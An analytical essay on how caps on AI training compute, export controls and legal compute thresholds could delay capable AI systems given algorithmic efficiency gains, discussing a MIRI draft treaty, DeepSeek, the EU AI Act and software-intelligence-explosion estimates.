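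For a worldwide cap, an annual rate between 1.57 and 3 therefore seems most suitable, though rapid progress in post-training could push it higher. At those rates, a cap 1,000 times too low would delay capable systems by 6 to 15 years, if the cap does not slow research.

### How a cap could slow research

A cap on computing power would probably slow research, because some methods show their advantage only in large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues argue that limits on compute make such gains harder to discover as well as to use. Conversely, Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that look good in small tests but fail in large ones. Researchers who could not run large tests would not know which ideas to keep.

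Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that progress in algorithms might be half as fast if training compute stopped growing. This would halve ln(g) in the formula and double the wait. A g of 3 would fall to about 1.7, and the wait for a 1,000-fold gap would rise from 6.3 years to 12.6.

Progress could also slow further each year as researchers use up the ideas that work at small scale. As an invented example, suppose efficiency grows by a factor of 3 in the first year, 3^0.9 (about 2.7) in the second and 3^0.81 (about 2.4) in the third, with the exponent shrinking by 10% each year. A 1,000-fold gain then takes 9.4 years. If the exponent shrinks by 20% a year instead, the total gain stays below 3⁵, or 243, and the system never fits under the cap. A moderate slowdown could therefore turn a delay of a few years into a permanent limit.

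Experiments need computing power too. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a standard economic model of how research produces ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the efficiency of the methods and E is the computing power used for experiments. A larger β means new ideas become harder to find more quickly, and a larger λ means extra experiments help more. If E grows exponentially, so does A. If E stops growing, A keeps improving, but more and more slowly. Nobody knows the right value of β, but if E stopped growing when A was tripling each year, a further 1,000-fold gain in A would take about 17 years if β were 0.25 and 56 years if it were 0.5.

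Whitfill and colleagues apply the model to time horizons, a measure from the research organisation METR. An AI system's time horizon is how long people take to do the software tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, while OpenAI's computing power for research and training also grew exponentially. In the model, halving the growth of computing power halves the growth of the time horizon.

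One forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under these projections, AI systems would reach a time horizon of one month in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. If systems must succeed 80% of the time, they would reach the same milestone seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown.

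As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. More training compute lengthened the time horizon at a fairly steady rate, although the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. Two families are weak evidence for a forecast to 2033. The forecasting model also assumes that computing power for experiments is the only limit on research, so more researchers, human or AI, would not help.

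Growth could slow like this without a new law. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds a year to the time needed to build it. Companies could keep making their training runs five times larger each year for another year or two by taking computing power from other uses, but that would leave less for experiments.

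*How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* considers a sudden cut instead of a freeze. It estimates that an AI company with a tenth of the computing power for research and training would progress about six times more slowly, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. The company would run fewer experiments, which would slow its search for better methods. With less computing power for training, it would also need better methods to reach the same capability, and each further improvement is harder to find.

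The derivation combines these effects. If the cut directly slows research by a factor m, and β again describes how quickly ideas become harder to find, the overall slowdown is:

N = m^(1/(1+β)) × 10^(β/(1+β))

If m is 3 and β is 1, N is the square root of 30, or about 5.5. If ideas do not become harder to find, β is 0 and N equals m. If they become harder to find very quickly, N approaches 10.

A cut in computing power also causes a shorter delay if it comes late. One commenter modelled a 90% cut to the leading company's computing power, combined with an attack on the chip supply chain, and estimated that it would delay superintelligence by about 7.5 years. The estimated delay fell to six months if the cut came just before the final training run was due to finish.

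In these models, the limit applies to a company's total computing power, whereas many proposed laws would limit only the size of a single training run. If the only limit were 10²⁴ FLOP per run, Colossus 2 could complete 3,400 runs of that size in 90 days. Such a cap would prevent tests at larger scales but leave plenty of computing power for smaller experiments, so g would probably fall less than it would after a cut in chips.

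### Limiting chips or limiting research

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that limits on hardware slow progress but cannot stop it, because some improvements work at every scale. They expect limits to hold back the largest gains, which they classify as dependent on compute. They also think companies with a lot of computing power are best placed to find the improvements that work on small computers, because those companies can test more ideas.

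The experiments support the claim that progress would continue, but not that it would be large. Together, the tested methods made small models 3.5 times as efficient, which covers less than a fifth of a 1,000-fold gap on a logarithmic scale.

Gundlach and colleagues emphasize the slowdown more. If most gains in efficiency come from a few methods that work better at scale, shortages of energy, limited chip production or regulation could substantially slow the improvement of algorithms. They conclude that the rapid growth in AI capabilities may be more fragile than people assume. Their evidence does not cover gains from better training text or post-training, which might continue even if computing power were capped.

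Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want to limit both chips and research. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that the United States and China would lead. Its aim is to prevent anyone from building AI much smarter than people until they can do so safely, which might take decades. The main limits are:

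| What the draft covers | Limit |
|---|---|
| Training runs that need approval and monitoring | Above 10²² FLOP |
| Training runs that the treaty bans | Above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Groups of chips that must be in monitored facilities | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s |

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds a ban on post-training above 10²³ FLOP, which would apply to further training of existing models.

Sixteen H100s cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025. At 40% utilisation, they could do 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, slightly more than the 1.7 × 10²³ that the 2012 Titan supercomputer could have done at 30%. An unmonitored group of 16 could exceed the monitoring threshold in 18 days but would need five years to reach the banned level.

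Better methods would soon make these numbers out of date. Scher and colleagues assume that efficiency improves threefold a year, so inspectors would have to monitor groups of chips a third as large each year to prevent the same capabilities. A limit of 16 H100s would fall to one in about two and a half years. MIRI estimates that an H100 is three to ten times as powerful as most consumer PC hardware, so the limit would reach ordinary computers one or two years later. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

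This is also their main reason for restricting research. They also worry about sudden advances like the Transformer, which by one estimate was worth about two years of ordinary progress, and about completely different kinds of AI that might need little computing power. The draft would ban or control research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. Inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that permitted training runs use only approved methods. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

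Under the delay formula, a cap on computing power 1,000 times below what a system needs would keep it out of reach for 20 years only if efficiency grew by less than a factor of 1.41 a year. The present rate is about 1.6, based on small-scale experiments, so restrictions would have to slow research but not stop it completely. The limit on efficiency gains would have to hold everywhere for the full 20 years, and a single advance as large as the Transformer would shorten the delay by almost six years.

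The draft treaty lets a technical body lower the thresholds as methods improve. This would reduce the need to control research but put more and more computers under supervision. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for such a treaty. They also accept that it would give up benefits from AI and create powers that governments could abuse, but they think an unrestricted race carries greater risks of both catastrophe and tyranny.

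### What export controls show

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, which provides a partial test of these arguments. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained DeepSeek-V3 on H800s, a less capable version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with the first export rules. Sanderson and colleagues report that training took 2.788 million GPU hours. Meta needed about 11 times as many, 30.84 million hours on H100s, to train Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well as DeepSeek-V3 or worse.

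It does not mean that methods had become eleven times as efficient. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and DeepSeek released V3 that December, so reading the difference as progress over time would imply a gain of more than 300 times a year. The models differ in several ways:

- DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, whereas Llama 3.1 405B uses all its parameters for every token. Meta's choice was an expensive one even for its time.
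- DeepSeek did some of the arithmetic with less precise numbers, which saves GPU hours without reducing the number of operations.
- The companies used different training text, and nobody outside them can measure how much that mattered.
- Some people doubt that DeepSeek's figures are reliable. Hours for the final model also leave out failed experiments.

Sanderson and colleagues take the case as evidence that even very effective controls cannot completely stop progress in the countries they target. That seems right, but the controls did hurt DeepSeek, whose chief executive said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

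Chinese companies also had stronger American models to follow, which they would not have had under a worldwide cap. DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months. Epoch AI finds this less surprising if efficiency improves severalfold each year, especially if DeepSeek relied heavily on distillation. It adds that distillation does not explain all of China's catching up.

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States alone stopped developing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. In December 2026, the best Chinese models were still some months behind the strongest public American ones, and the leading American companies had better models that they had not released. The formula predicts roughly this gap for a company that is catching up. With a tenth of the leader's training compute, it would be ten months behind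 at Scher's median rate of 16-fold a year and about seven months behind at 60-fold. The agreement is only suggestive, because outsiders don't know how much computing power most of these companies use.

### Why fixed legal thresholds come to cover less

Some laws already use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4 was the first model above that level, and MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed it by 2025.

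More models exceed the threshold as budgets grow, but better methods also let developers train models with the same capabilities while staying below it. The table shows how much compute would match what 10²⁵ FLOP can produce today.

| Time from now | 1.57 times a year | 3 times a year | 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²³ |
| 5 years | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.1 × 10²² | 1.0 × 10²⁰ |

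The last figure is hard to believe, because the Earth Simulator of 2002 could have done 10²⁰ FLOP in under four months and efficiency gains tend to be smaller on small training runs. But even at the slowest rate, the threshold would be ten times too high after five years.

By 2025, developers could already train highly capable models with less computation than the European threshold, which GPT-4 had exceeded two years earlier. Scher and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1, trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, trained with about 5 × 10²⁴, as close to the most capable models of that year.

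Some changes reduce the necessary compute all at once. Epoch AI cites an estimate that teaching models to reason at length improved results on some science and maths tests about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. A threshold based on training compute also excludes the compute a model uses to answer, and the usual count for a distilled model leaves out the compute used to train its teacher model.

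Regulators can lower the compute threshold, but they would then also have to supervise many harmless models. A threshold based on what a model can do would avoid this problem. Sanderson and colleagues think that capability tests may work for particular dangerous abilities, but that nobody has an accepted way to measure general capability for legal purposes.

### If AI systems do the research

All these estimates assume that people do most of the research, but AI systems are taking over some of it. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's programming tool Codex completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in spring 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. If automated researchers found better methods much faster, a cap on training compute would delay capable systems for much less time. If methods became 100 times more efficient each year, a cap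 1,000 times too low to train a capable system would delay it by a year and a half.

A software intelligence explosion is a scenario in which this process speeds itself up. Better methods make AI systems more capable or let them run on less computing power, so the same chips can do more research, which leads to still better methods. Whether progress accelerates depends on r, defined so that doubling the total amount of research multiplies efficiency by 2^r. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last, and if r is below 1, progress gradually slows down.

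Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that efficiency could still improve by a factor of 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ after AI takes over AI research. If that is right, even the low end would be enough to overcome a cap on computing power 1,000 times below what a capable system would otherwise need.

The main objection is that automated researchers would still need chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* considered two such obstacles in 2025. Fixed computing power limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of models could take months. The paper argued that better methods would ease both, because experiments and training runs would need less computing power.

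By 2026 a third obstacle looked more serious. If progress comes partly from running known methods at larger scales, more research cannot replace the missing compute. In Forethought's example, holding training compute constant halves the rate of progress, which also halves r. An estimate of 1.5 would fall to 0.75 and no longer imply acceleration. Forethought accepts that this could very plausibly prevent an intelligence explosion.

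Ho reached a similar view for Epoch AI. Existing estimates of r range around 1. He thinks many of them underestimate past progress, and that correcting this would raise r several-fold, but he thinks they also ignore the contribution of larger training runs. He now considers an explosion less likely than before, and puts the chance of a 100,000-fold efficiency gain within a year at about 15%. At that rate, a cap on computing power set 1,000 times too low would delay capable systems for about seven months.

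Better data might be easier to find under a cap on computing power. Patel and Han report the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's argument that automated researchers could improve training text simply by training models on different versions and comparing the results. But Forethought expects data to become harder to improve once AI systems surpass people. Developers now get much of their best data from human experts and from software that people wrote. Beyond human level, AI systems would have to create better examples than any that exist.

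A related problem is that an AI system might be worse at using a method it had just invented. Present models understand the Transformer partly because people have written millions of explanations and programs about it, and no such material would exist for a new method. Forethought expects both problems to make each step take longer, perhaps by 50%, but not to stop progress from accelerating.

In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that even millions of AI researchers might make only limited progress if they cannot divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results.

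Scher and colleagues conclude from this uncertainty that a cap should come before AI systems can do most AI research. Once such systems exist, they could find methods that make up for the missing hardware, and preventing that would require limits on running models as well as on training them.
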